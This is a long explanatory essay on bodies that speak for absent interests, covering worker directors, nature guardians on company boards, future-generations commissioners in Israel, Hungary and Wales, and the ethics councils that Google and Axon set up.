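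German codetermination leaves out many of a company's employees. In 2017 the tourism group TUI had more than 10,000 employees in Germany and almost 40,000 in other European Union (EU) countries. Employees filled half of the supervisory board's seats, but only those working in Germany could vote or stand for election. Šmejkal writes in *The ECJ's erzberger ruling* that this excluded 80 per cent of the workforce.

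Konrad Erzberger, a TUI shareholder, argued in the German courts that this exclusion broke EU law. According to *ECJ proceedings on codetermination*, he wanted a supervisory board made up solely of shareholders' representatives, not votes for the staff abroad. If he had won, the German employees could have lost their directors, and the foreign employees would have gained none.

A Berlin court referred the question to the EU's highest court, which ruled against him in *Erzberger v TUI*. The court's press release, *The German Law on employee participation is compatible with EU law* (2017), gives separate reasons for two groups of workers. EU rules on the free movement of workers do not cover someone who has always worked for a TUI subsidiary in Spain, for example, and does not intend to move. They do cover someone who transfers from Germany to Spain, but they don't protect that person from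 every disadvantage of moving. Germany may therefore limit board elections to people who work there.

The ruling establishes what EU law allows, but not whether TUI's worker directors could speak fairly for colleagues in Spain. They probably could on a question such as workplace safety, because the two groups want much the same thing. But if TUI had to close an office in either Hanover or Madrid, directors elected by employees in Germany would have an obvious reason to close the one in Madrid. Under the American rules on virtual representation, a conflict like this would stop one heir from binding another. German company law has no equivalent test for employees abroad.

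### Britain's listening director

The UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to listed companies, offers a much weaker arrangement. According to a comparison of the Irish and British codes published by the stock exchange operator Euronext (2024), a board can engage with its workforce by appointing a director from the workforce, setting up a formal advisory panel, or designating a non-executive director, meaning a board member who is not one of the company's managers. It can also combine these methods.

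A company that chooses the last option can give the task to someone already on its board. That director might visit warehouses, meet staff and report their concerns to colleagues. The workforce gets no new vote on the board and no right to choose or dismiss the person who listens to it. The duty to use one of the three methods is also flexible. The Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) says that companies may depart from such a provision if they give a good enough explanation.

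A board could easily name a director to represent future generations in the same way, but that director could not meet them. Some companies have gone further by appointing directors to represent nature.

The German system relies on voters who are affected by the directors' decisions. A machinist at Siemens can see whether the worker directors protected her plant. If they didn't, she can support other candidates at the next election or sign a petition to remove them sooner. Unborn people can't do any of this, so even if a company reserved ten of its twenty seats for future generations and gave their side the casting vote, someone now alive would have to choose the ten directors and decide whether they had failed.

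## Board seats for nature and future generations

Faith In Nature, a soap and shampoo maker in Manchester with about 100 staff, has had a director to represent nature since September 2022. It says it was the first company in the world to appoint one. A few other companies have given nature or future people a named place in their governance. Their owners had to decide who would speak for these absent parties, how much power that person would have, and whether anyone could later take it away.

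### A director for nature

According to Consumers International, the idea came from two creative directors, Anne Hopkins and Simeon Rose. On a walk after an eight-hour board meeting, Hopkins asked what would happen if nature really were the boss. Two environmental law groups, Lawyers for Nature and the Earth Law Center, turned the question into a legal design.

Faith In Nature changed its articles of association, the company's internal rules, to require at least one director called a Nature Guardian, because English law doesn't let a company appoint the natural world itself as a director. The law firm Boodle Hatfield's *Nature takes a seat in the boardroom* (2022) reports that the articles define nature as "the natural world and all non-human species that inhabit it". The guardian therefore doesn't represent future people.

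Another law firm's summary, Bates Wells' *Consider the lilies*, lists the other main changes:

- The company's objects now include having a positive impact on nature and minimising harm to it, as far as its size and resources allow.
- All directors must pay particular regard to the company's effect on nature.
- The board needs the guardian present when it discusses a "Nature Reserved Matter", and the guardian may send it written material beforehand.
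- The board must explain itself fully if it disagrees with the guardian on such a matter, or if the guardian is removed.
- Each year the board must send shareholders a report on the company's impact on nature, which the guardian has to approve.

The guardian can vote on all board business, including matters that have little to do with the environment, but has no veto. In answers published at the launch, Faith In Nature said nature would become its 11th voting director, so the other ten could always outvote the guardian. By comparison, even the weaker German system gives workers a third of the seats.

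The guardian also has the same legal duties as the other directors. These include promoting the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, as the lawyer Simon Tilling explained in comments republished in Steptoe's *The Guardian Quotes Simon Tilling on Company's Decision to Appoint Director*. The new objects leave more room to put nature first, but a guardian who concluded that the company should stop making shampoo would find it hard to vote for that.

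The Faith In Nature board also decides what counts as a reserved matter, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Appointing Nature to the Board* (2024), a law firm's comparison of two companies' articles of association. The board could avoid having to explain itself on a difficult subject by leaving it off the list. Faith In Nature's *Nature on the Board Year 2 Report* describes a more generous practice, in which the guardian decides which matters concern nature, but a less friendly board could go back to the written rule.

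### Who speaks for nature

Lawyers for Nature and the Earth Law Center designed the seat and were the first to fill it, sharing the role. Brontie Ansell, a co-founder of Lawyers for Nature and a law lecturer at the University of Essex, acted for her group. Faith In Nature argued that the designers could refine the role by doing it. It promised to pay the guardian like any other non-executive director, so that the person could give independent advice without fear. This also meant that the designers, who were best placed to find fault with the scheme, had a paid position in it.

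In early 2024 the company brought in Juliet Rose, a plant scientist and head of development at the Eden Project, an environmental charity. She worked alongside Ansell for six months before taking over. The company had intended guardians to serve for no more than about two years, with a group of other experts around them. By December 2025 Rose had not formed that group, and the company was discussing a longer term with her. A longer term would let her learn the business properly, but a guardian who wants to be reappointed also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

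Earth Law Center's *Nature (as) Director Legal Templates Handbook* sets out stricter options. Under the strictest, an independent committee of experts or charities nominates the director, and the company can remove that person only after an investigation. Under the least strict, the board chooses and removes the director and must give reasons for a removal. Faith In Nature's removal rule is close to this last option.

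Shareholders with 75 per cent of the votes can delete the seat from the articles. Dismissing an individual guardian is easier, because British company law lets a simple majority remove any director after special notice. Faith In Nature acknowledged at the launch that it could legally abolish the seat, but asked what the point would be. Environmental groups could not sue to prevent the abolition, because the articles give no rights to anyone except the company.

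### Plastic, palm oil and a year without votes

In the first year only two questions went to a vote, one about plastic and one about palm oil. The whole board, including the guardian, agreed on both. The first vote led the company to move its best-selling products into aluminium bottles in 2024. The second ended the company's plan to produce its own palm oil. Carefully produced palm oil can be one of the more sustainable oils because oil palms yield so much, but the company could not make the project profitable.

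The guardian's influence was clearest in early 2024, when the Sumatran Orangutan Society, a conservation charity, had finished the first phase of a palm oil research project and wanted the company to fund a larger one. The directors worried that the resulting oil would be too expensive for their own products. They voted unanimously against funding the project, but the guardian agreed only on the condition that the company set the money aside for research into alternative oils. The board accepted, so the company could not simply keep the money.

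The company also credits the seat with changing how its staff work. When it relaunched its range in July 2024, the sourcing team chose tea tree oil from farmers who were restoring koala habitat. Neither the board nor the guardian had requested this, but the team had got into the habit of asking what nature would say. This change in habit may be the seat's most important effect, but it is hard to verify because a company that had sold natural products for half a century might have chosen the same oil anyway.

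The third year was much quieter. Faith In Nature's *Nature on the Board Year 3 Report* (December 2025) states that no director, including the guardian, voted on anything. The company was moving its manufacturing to a larger site and trying to keep up with demand. Rose worked on staff training, supply-chain data and a small wildflower meadow beside the factory. The company also counted its four-day week among the year's achievements because staff could spend the extra day outdoors.

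Faith In Nature says it would "absolutely not" have done as much without the seat, but the company also promotes the model to others. Researchers at the University of Sydney have studied its board since the first year and should be able to give a more independent view, though they had not published their findings by the time of the third report.

### House of Hackney's observer

House of Hackney, a London company that sells wallpaper and fabrics, followed in November 2023 with a board seat for nature and future generations. Its articles define future generations as seven generations of humans, plants and animals, counted from the present. One person represents both nature and future generations, and would have to argue both sides if future people stood to gain from something that harmed nature.

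The company calls this person a director, but the first holder could attend and speak but not vote. The articles were otherwise stricter than Faith In Nature's, since they listed the reserved matters instead of leaving the list to the board. They also protected the investors. Stevens & Bolton found that the investors' representative had significant influence over who became guardian. The representative could also waive the requirement for the guardian to be present, with the board's cooperation.

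Ansell also held this seat for the first 18 months. The company then advertised the position, received hundreds of applications and appointed a successor. In its *Impact Report 2025* (2025), House of Hackney promised to give the new director a vote in the future.

While Ansell was there, House of Hackney ended lucrative contracts with large retailers whose production standards it considered too low, according to its *One Year On* (2024). It also agreed to part ways with its private equity investors and raised more than £800,000 through crowdfunding to help buy them out. Ansell may have encouraged these decisions, but the founders already held a majority of the shares and the investors' term was ending. She wrote that the founders and managers "didn't actually need a board position" to reach this way of thinking.

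Consultants calculated the social and environmental costs of the company's two best-selling products, and the results suggested that it should spend 3 to 5 per cent of its sales revenue on reducing the harm its products cause. The company was setting aside 1 per cent for all its social and environmental projects, and decided that the business was too small to spend more. A guardian without a vote could only try to persuade the company, and a single vote would not have changed the outcome if the other directors all opposed an increase.

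As at Faith In Nature, shareholders can abolish this seat with 75 per cent of their votes. The buyout makes that less likely for now, because it removed the investors with the most obvious reason to want the guardian gone. But the seat still depends on the founders' goodwill.

### Six custodians at Riversimple

In *Future Guardian Governance*, Riversimple, a British developer of hydrogen cars, names six custodians, one each for the environment, customers, the community, staff, investors and commercial partners. None is specifically for future people. Separate custodians avoid House of Hackney's problem of one person speaking for groups that may disagree. If a new factory would bring jobs but pollute a river, the staff and environment custodians can argue about it openly.

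The founder, Hugo Spowers, told the environmental news site edie that he had considered employee ownership but did not think it represented society's interests. He wanted to separate the right to profits from the right to control the company. Shareholders would receive the profits, but investors would have no priority over the other groups. According to *Riversimple*, a case study by the Wellbeing Economy Alliance, the board must balance and protect the benefits of all six groups.

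Published accounts differ on how much power the custodians have. According to edie, the six groups hold control. FDSD, a British foundation for democracy and sustainable development, describes something closer to an advisory panel. The custodians meet regularly, and the executive board receives a summary of what they say.

The difference matters because the custodians can prevent investors or anyone else from abolishing their role only if they hold the votes needed to change the company's constitution. The company is still developing its vehicles, according to Riversimple's *Investors*, so the custodians have not yet had to protect anyone from a profitable car business.

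### Patagonia's voting shares

In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, founder of the American outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family transferred all the company's voting shares, about 2 per cent of the total, to a new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 per cent, non-voting shares worth about $3 billion, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that uses the company's dividends to fight the environmental crisis, according to Fortune's *Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard what will happen to his company now* (2022).

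In a letter on Patagonia's website, Chouinard explained why he had rejected the usual choices of selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange. A buyer might not have kept the company's values or its staff, and he expected that a listing would put even well-meaning managers under too much pressure for short-term gains.

The trust approves appointments to the board and changes to the company's charter. According to Fast Company Middle East, the trust can also dismiss the chief executive if the board fails to do so, and it can never sell its shares. An independent "Protector" acts as the trust's enforcer.

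No investor can undo this arrangement, because the trust has every vote, and Chouinard cannot cancel it as an owner because he has given his shares away. But members of his family and their closest advisers oversee the trust. The law firm Withers concluded in *Clothing company Patagonia is gifted to non-profit the Holdfast Collective* (2022) that decision-making "remains fundamentally with the founder and his family". The structure protects Patagonia's purpose very well from outside buyers, but it offers much less protection if the people who run the trust change their minds.

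The Holdfast Collective holds nearly all of Patagonia's shares but has no say in how the company is run. Patagonia has therefore given its spare profits to environmental causes and left control with people who care about those causes. When asked to compare its own scheme with Patagonia's, Faith In Nature replied that few companies could afford to give away their profits, but any company could change how it makes decisions.

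### The charge of publicity

Faith In Nature expected people to call its appointment of a nature director clever marketing. Simeon Rose, the company's brand director, was one of the two people who had the idea, and the company never denied wanting attention. It called the appointment "a piece of storytelling" that was also a real change to its constitution.

The annual reports are the better evidence that the scheme is more than an empty gesture. The company writes them, but the guardian checks them and adds a reply that the company doesn't edit. A company interested only in good publicity would probably not have announced that its well-known director had not voted for a whole year. At the launch, the company's main defence was that Lawyers for Nature and the Earth Law Center would never have supported an empty gesture. Their support is weak evidence because both groups designed the scheme,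 took the first seats and hoped to persuade other companies to adopt the idea.

The guardians argue instead from how people behave in meetings. In her 2024 reply, Juliet Rose disagreed that ordinary directors can simply educate themselves about nature. She thought a face and a voice in the room made nature harder to forget or oversimplify. Ansell conceded that House of Hackney's observer role might look like "lip service", but blamed legal difficulties and wrote that the company was already working to share more power.

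Publicity may protect these seats. The law lets shareholders abolish them quietly, but a company that has advertised its nature director around the world would be embarrassed to dismiss that director. Bates Wells expects "catastrophic" reputational damage for any company caught abusing the model. This risk most deters consumer brands whose customers care about the environment, and it would do little to deter a company that sells industrial chemicals to other companies.

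Attention has also helped the idea spread. Faith In Nature counted about 25 organisations that had adopted some version of it by December 2025. Norsys, a French digital services company with 600 employees, gave nature a voting seat in November 2024, according to *Nature in the boardroom*, an article from the business school IÉSEG. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Faith in Nature (UK)* lists a Dutch foundation that has put a porpoise named Sedna on its board and a Scottish marine science association that has given the ocean a board seat.

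### Future people in the laboratory

Companies that appoint a guardian usually care about the cause already, so their records can't show how much difference the guardian made. An experiment can compare similar groups with and without such a person. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo began a line of research called Future Design, in which living people play the role of future people.

Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and colleagues (2017), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea with a game. Groups of three played one after another, each representing a generation. The members of each group talked and then chose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable option that left later groups no worse off.

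Suppose the first group can share $36 by taking the selfish option or $27 by taking the sustainable one. If it takes the $36, both amounts fall by $9 for the next group, which must choose between $27 and $18. If it takes the $27, the next group has the same choice. The selfish option always pays a group $9 more. But four selfish groups in a row would earn a total of $90 ($36, $27, $18 and $9), while four sustainable groups would earn $108.

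In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. These groups chose the sustainable option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for groups without such a member.

This is a large difference for a person with no veto to make, but part of it may be due to the small size of the groups. In a group of three that follows its majority, a member told to favour the future needs to persuade only one other. On Faith In Nature's board of eleven, the guardian would have to persuade five of the other ten. The players also risked only a few dollars each and had no power to replace the member who spoke for the future.

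The dispositions of a group's members also affect what it chooses. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2017) reports results from the game in Bangladesh. Rural groups chose the sustainable option much more often than urban ones, and groups with more cooperative members also chose it more often. A founder who picks considerate directors may therefore do as much for future people as one who adds a seat for them.

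In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba tried the method on real policy. It asked some groups of residents to plan for 2060 from their present point of view, and others to imagine that they already lived in that year. The two kinds of group set noticeably different priorities and then negotiated a joint plan (Hara, Yoshioka, Kuroda and colleagues, 2019, *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations*). The residents playing future people had to bargain with neighbours who would pay for the plan. This put them closer to a guardian's position than players in the laboratory game, although they gave up the role when the exercise ended.

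## Public commissioners for future generations in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Israel, Hungary and Wales have each appointed a full-time commissioner, with staff and legal powers, to speak for future people. All three offices are public bodies that oversee lawmakers, ministries or local services. Each has depended for its funding and existence on politicians, including some it was supposed to check. Israel's office lasted one five-year term, and Hungary's lost its independence in less than four years. The Welsh office, whose powers are weaker, is ten years old.

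### Shlomo Shoham's right to more time

In March 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations as part of the parliament. According to the bill's explanatory notes, translated in the Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations*, politicians solve the problems their voters care about and leave the consequences to a later government.

A panel of three Knesset members and three academics recommended candidates for commissioner. The Speaker appointed one of them with the approval of the House Committee, which handles the parliament's internal affairs. The Speaker could renew the five-year term, and could remove a commissioner early only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious criminal conviction. Israel's only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to a Knesset committee.

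The Knesset's staff sent Shoham every bill, and he picked out those that mattered most to future generations. The law listed twelve relevant fields, including health, education and the economy, but not defence or foreign affairs. When he picked a bill, the chair of the committee handling it had to invite him to the debate and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of his opinion went to the full parliament with the bill.

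Shoham had no vote or veto, so this preparation time was his only formal means of slowing legislation. The English translation does not make clear whether he or the chair decided how much time was reasonable. A few weeks' delay would hardly matter for most bills, but a government trying to pass a budget before a deadline might make concessions to avoid it. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that the commission had an informal veto over lawmaking. But in a passage quoted in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), Shoham wrote that a commissioner who caused delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He therefore rarely used the power, and then only informally and behind the scenes.

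Israel's commissioner could also demand documents from any body that the country's public auditor could inspect, such as a ministry, a local council or a state company. A minister could withhold material that might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety.

Shoham later described his work to the Knesset House Committee (*Minutes No. 127*, 2010). In five years his office had dealt with 273 matters, including 93 bills, and written 145 position papers and opinions. He usually supported a bill and asked for changes. He said his office had started the Knesset's move to raise the retirement age. He had also sat on the steering committee for a compulsory pensions law, drawn up after bad forecasts left the pension funds in deficit, and had promoted a bill to control development along the Mediterranean coast.

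These numbers measure how hard the office worked but not how often it led the Knesset to change a bill, and influence behind the scenes leaves little evidence.

### An empty post

Shoham's term ended in 2006, the year Israel got a new prime minister and the Knesset a new Speaker. That October Avigdor Yitzhaki, who chaired the governing coalition, asked the House Committee to speed up a bill to abolish the post. According to the Knesset House Committee's *Minutes No. 45* (2006), he agreed with the principle behind the post but had made little use of the office's work, and thought the office poor value at 5 million shekels (a little over $1 million at the time). He promised a better arrangement soon. He wanted the bill passed quickly because a new commissioner would have a legally protected term, which would make changes difficult.

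The Knesset could leave the commissioner's post empty without dismissing anyone, because the law required the Speaker to appoint a successor before the old term ended only "if at all possible". No successor took office. In November 2010 the post still existed in law but was vacant, and the House Committee was considering another bill, from Yariv Levin and Moshe Gafni, to abolish it.

Gafni complained that legal advisers, the public auditor and the Supreme Court already constrained elected members. Levin wanted data about long-term effects, which the Knesset's research centre could supply, but not recommendations. He said he could argue with another member as an equal, but not with "the oracle of Delphi". He accepted that he was free to vote against a commissioner's advice, but complained that the commissioner's public authority would put him at a disadvantage when he did.

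Dov Khenin, another member, replied that the research centre could present facts but not a point of view, and that politics is biased towards the short term. An environmental campaigner added that lobbyists of every kind came to the Knesset, but none on behalf of future generations.

The office's supporters offered concessions. Shoham was willing to give up the delay power. Nitzan Horowitz suggested letting each new Knesset replace the commissioner, which would have removed much of the independence that a fixed term was meant to protect. These offers did not persuade Levin, because he objected to the commissioner giving opinions at all.

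Shoham thought the campaign against his office had started with the change of government, after he had supported long-term measures that hurt particular interests. A Knesset researcher quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development attributed the abolition to the commission's cost and to members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. The minutes contain some evidence for each explanation.

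Israeli politicians have since tried to revive the idea. Five Knesset members proposed a new commission in the *Commission for Future Generations Bill* (2021). Naama Lazimi's *Protection of the Rights of Future Generations Bill* (2023) proposed a council whose head would describe the possible consequences of a government action but take no position for or against it. Levin had wanted a similar limit.

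### Sándor Fülöp's demotion

Hungary based its office on the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public authorities. Parliament created the post in 2007 after the campaign group Védegylet (Protect the Future), supported by the country's president, lobbied for it. Sándor Fülöp took office in May 2008 and had about 40 staff by December, according to the research project CONVERGE.

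The president nominated the ombudsman for a six-year term, and two-thirds of parliament had to agree. Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, describes the powers as strong and very specific. Fülöp could investigate environmental damage, and an interview in the journal Solutions lists enforcing environmental law as part of his mission. He could also take cases to court, which people harmed by a company's decision often lack the standing to do.

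In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution. The constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, together with a new law on ombudsmen. Until then, Hungary had four commissioners, for civil rights, minority rights, privacy and future generations, according to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament's *The State Audit Office*. The new system had a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and Fülöp became a deputy.

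He resigned that August (International Ombudsman Institute, *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office*). The merged office, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, links his resignation to the merger in its own history, *The Role of the Ombudsman*.

Parliament kept the deputy's post and still fills it by a two-thirds vote. It elected Fülöp's successor, Marcel Szabó, by 335 votes to 6, according to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *Parliament has elected Dr. Marcel Szabó Deputy Ombudsman*. But the main commissioner now has a say in who gets the job. Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman* reports that the commissioner nominated a later deputy, Gyula Bándi.

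The commissioner and the deputy can comment on draft laws and receive complaints, some of which may lead to a review by the Constitutional Court, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development. The deputy still speaks for future generations in Hungary, but works under a commissioner who must also protect children, national minorities and other vulnerable groups.

### The Welsh commissioner's first ten years

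The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 places most duties on public bodies. Councils, health boards and the Welsh Government must set well-being objectives and follow five "ways of working", which include thinking long term and preventing problems. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, names the Auditor General and a Future Generations Commissioner as overseers. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for a single seven-year term. According to a description published by Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, the Welsh commissioner has about 20 staff and promotes sustainable development, encourages public bodies to consider long-term effects and monitors what they do.

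The commissioner's strongest tool is a review under section 20 of the act, which examines how a public body is protecting future generations and ends in recommendations. The body must take reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course, and it must publish its response. Rose counted this duty to explain as hard power, but it cannot stop a decision. The present commissioner, Derek Walker, has continued to use these reviews, including the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) on Project Ynni (the Welsh word for energy).

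In a written answer to the Senedd in March 2026 (*WQ98173*), the Welsh Government credited the office's reviews with changing the processes they examined and named the commissioner as a leading factor behind a 2023 duty on socially responsible public purchasing. Ministers choose the commissioner, so their praise is not independent, although the office had reviewed the government itself in 2022.

A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, was more critical that month. It found that progress had been slow and mixed and that few members of the public knew about the act (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026). It also found that public bodies still put immediate budget pressures first and that the act lacked the power to hold them to account. The Caerphilly Observer reported that one committee member, the former government law officer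 Mick Antoniw, warned of a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". It also reported evidence that the budget was laughable.

The act requires public bodies to prevent problems, yet the health service's funding for prevention had fallen. The commissioner could criticise this publicly but could not restore the funding. His 2025 report called the fall "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

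In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee called for the next government to reform the act before the 2030 election. The committee, which had members from four parties, including Labour and the Conservatives, did not want to abolish the office. Walker welcomed its findings in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter*. At least for now, the office seems more likely to be ignored than abolished.

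Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, has remained outspoken. In October 2026 he warned ministers not to "take Wales backwards" before an announcement on the M4 motorway. *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* is another public appeal for something he has no power to order.

The office also has to imagine the people it represents. The *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026) opens with a foreword by Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050, who thanks the Wales of the past for clean air and difficult decisions. This is a portrayal in Saward's sense, which no real child of 2050 can correct.

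### Did power cost two offices their independence?

The three histories suggest a trade-off between an office's power and its survival, since the offices in Israel and Hungary could obstruct others and lost their independence, while the advisory office in Wales survived. Israel offers the best direct evidence, because members of the Knesset openly complained of interference.

Three cases are very few, however. If exactly one of the three offices survived and power had no effect, the survivor would still be the weakest one time in three. The details don't fit the theory especially well either. Fülöp could go to court and Shoham could not, yet Hungary kept a reduced version of its office while Israel's disappeared. The Welsh office is also less distinctive than the contrast suggests. Debisso and Szabó (2021) consider it much closer to the Hungarian model than Norway's children's ombudsman is.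 Szabó had succeeded Fülöp as deputy and knew that model well.

A change of government could explain both losses. Israel's post fell vacant in an election year, and Hungary's reorganisation followed a landslide election. Labour led the Welsh Government from before the act until the 2026 election, so until then the Welsh office did not have to outlast the party that created it. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), a new government will now set its own well-being objectives. How it treats the commissioner will be better evidence than the previous ten years of whether the office can survive a change of government. Hungary's reform also merged offices with different subjects, so it is weak evidence of hostility to future generations in particular.

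Cost is a less convincing explanation. Yitzhaki raised it, but 5 million shekels is a small sum for a national parliament, and he would probably have found the expense easier to justify if he had valued the advice. Fülöp had about twice as many staff as the Welsh commissioner, but because his office had both the staff and its legal powers, their effects are hard to separate.

An office's survival may depend more on whom it obstructs than on how much power it has. Shoham commented on the work of the people who voted on his budget. The Welsh commissioner mostly examines councils, health boards and ministers, so ordinary members of the Senedd can ask for a stronger act without adding much to their own work. On this reading, a guardian body can have considerable power and still last if the people it obstructs are not the ones who can abolish it. Three cases can't establish that either, but it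 fits Levin's complaint better than a simple trade-off between power and survival does, since he still wanted to abolish the post after Shoham had offered to give up the power of delay.

### What carries over to companies

A parliament can usually repeal its own laws, and a two-thirds majority in Hungary's could rewrite the constitution. A company can make a guardian body harder to abolish, as Patagonia did by giving every voting share to a trust. The fate of the three offices is therefore a better guide to arrangements like Faith In Nature's, which shareholders with enough votes can remove, than to Patagonia's. Opponents of a company's guardian may also never have to explain themselves in public, whereas Levin and Gafni did.

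Israel's failure to replace Shoham is the most useful warning for companies. Strict rules on dismissal did not protect his office after his term ended, because nobody outside the Knesset could fill the vacancy. A company could set a deadline for replacing its guardian and let an outside body make the appointment if the board missed it.

Shoham's right to documents would also be valuable in a company, where managers control most of the information. They would probably want an exception for trade secrets, like the one Israeli ministers had for state security, and someone other than the managers would need to decide when it applied. A right to preparation time could be even stronger in a company than in a parliament, because delaying a product by a few weeks can cost a lot of money. Managers would have a strong reason to get rid of it for the same reason.

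## Ethics advisory councils at technology companies

A company that wants outside advice without the risk of being blocked can set up a council with no power. The members are usually academics, lawyers and campaigners who meet a few times a year and have no seat on the company's board. Google and Axon, the maker of the Taser stun gun, set up such councils. The AI developer DeepMind, which Google owns, tried to get an arrangement with more legal force. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board the final say over individual posts.

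### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider some of the company's hardest questions about AI, such as facial recognition.

Google chose the eight members, who included a philosopher, a privacy economist, a former deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. The announcement did not mention pay or any right to see unreleased products. According to The Japan Times (2019), the council could only make recommendations, meant for other companies and researchers as well as Google. Google did not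 promise to follow them, or to explain why if it didn't.

The first serious disagreement was about who should be on the council. Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees published an open letter on 1 April calling for James's removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Almost a thousand people had signed, including academics and others in the industry, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019).

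Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives, and a council without conservatives would have left out a large part of the American public. But immigrants and transgender people have particular reasons to fear facial recognition, and Google had asked someone many of them distrusted to advise on it. These groups had no say in the choice, while Google's employees had some influence because the company needed their work.

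On 4 April, before the council had met, Google added three sentences to the top of its original announcement, saying that the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon started its AI ethics board in 2018. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the company picked the first members, who then suggested and approved later ones. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some donated or declined the money.

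Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join its ethics board refused. More than 40 organisations signed an open letter warning that the board would have "no legitimacy" unless people from heavily policed communities were central to its work.

Members signed non-disclosure agreements and in return could question Axon's engineers about products still in development. The 2019 report stated that the company had never refused them information. The board advised on products rather than approving them, but Axon promised in writing to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it.

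For a few years, Axon's arrangement with its AI ethics board worked fairly well. The company accepted the board's 2019 advice not to put facial recognition on police body cameras. It also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about a plan to mount Tasers on drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the plan. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, in which police face an armed person whom they might otherwise shoot. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer has to come dangerously close or use a gun. A drone could fire the Taser while the officer stayed back.

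The members designed a small trial with strict conditions. A human would make every decision to fire, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first, and local legislators would have to authorise its use. In May 2022 the members voted 8–4 against running even this trial.

The four members in favour thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority took the prospect of fewer deaths seriously but doubted that the safeguards would work in practice across some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. They also worried that competitors would copy the product without the safeguards.

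### Nine resignations

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. Remote operators would fly them using cameras in the schools.

The board had never assessed this use. It had not had a chance to explain its vote to Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. Axon told the members shortly before its public announcement. Their chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith to consult them first, as the company's principles required (quoted in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

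Nine of the twelve members resigned, including the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, who had voted for the police trial. Her resignation suggests that some members objected more to the broken promise and the plan for schools than to the basic idea of a Taser on a drone.

Axon paused the project a day before the nine departing members published their reasons, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. One of them had already told Reuters that they were leaving when Smith announced the pause on Sunday 5 June "in light of feedback". MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Smith called it unfortunate that they had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

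### What resignation can do

There is a good case for advisers without formal power. Managers are more willing to show unfinished plans to people who can't veto them, and an unfinished design is easy to change. Advisers can also be blunter than directors. Faith In Nature's guardian, as a director, has a legal duty to promote the company's success, whereas Axon's advisers could tell it to drop a product without considering how much the product would earn. If the company ignores them, they can resign publicly and damage the reputation it hoped to improve by appointing them.

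Axon's history supports much of this. The board reviewed the drone plan at an early stage and voted against it. Axon announced the project anyway, but paused it within three days, just after learning that most of the board was leaving. The resignations were probably the main cause, although Smith did not mention them and the plan had attracted plenty of other criticism.

The pause was only a partial success. By January 2023 Smith was again promoting drones in schools, although Axon called them an idea and not a product. In September 2023 the company told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones and had none for sale. It had also bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. It is hard to know how much the resignations delayed a product, because Friedman had thought from the start that any product was a couple of years away.

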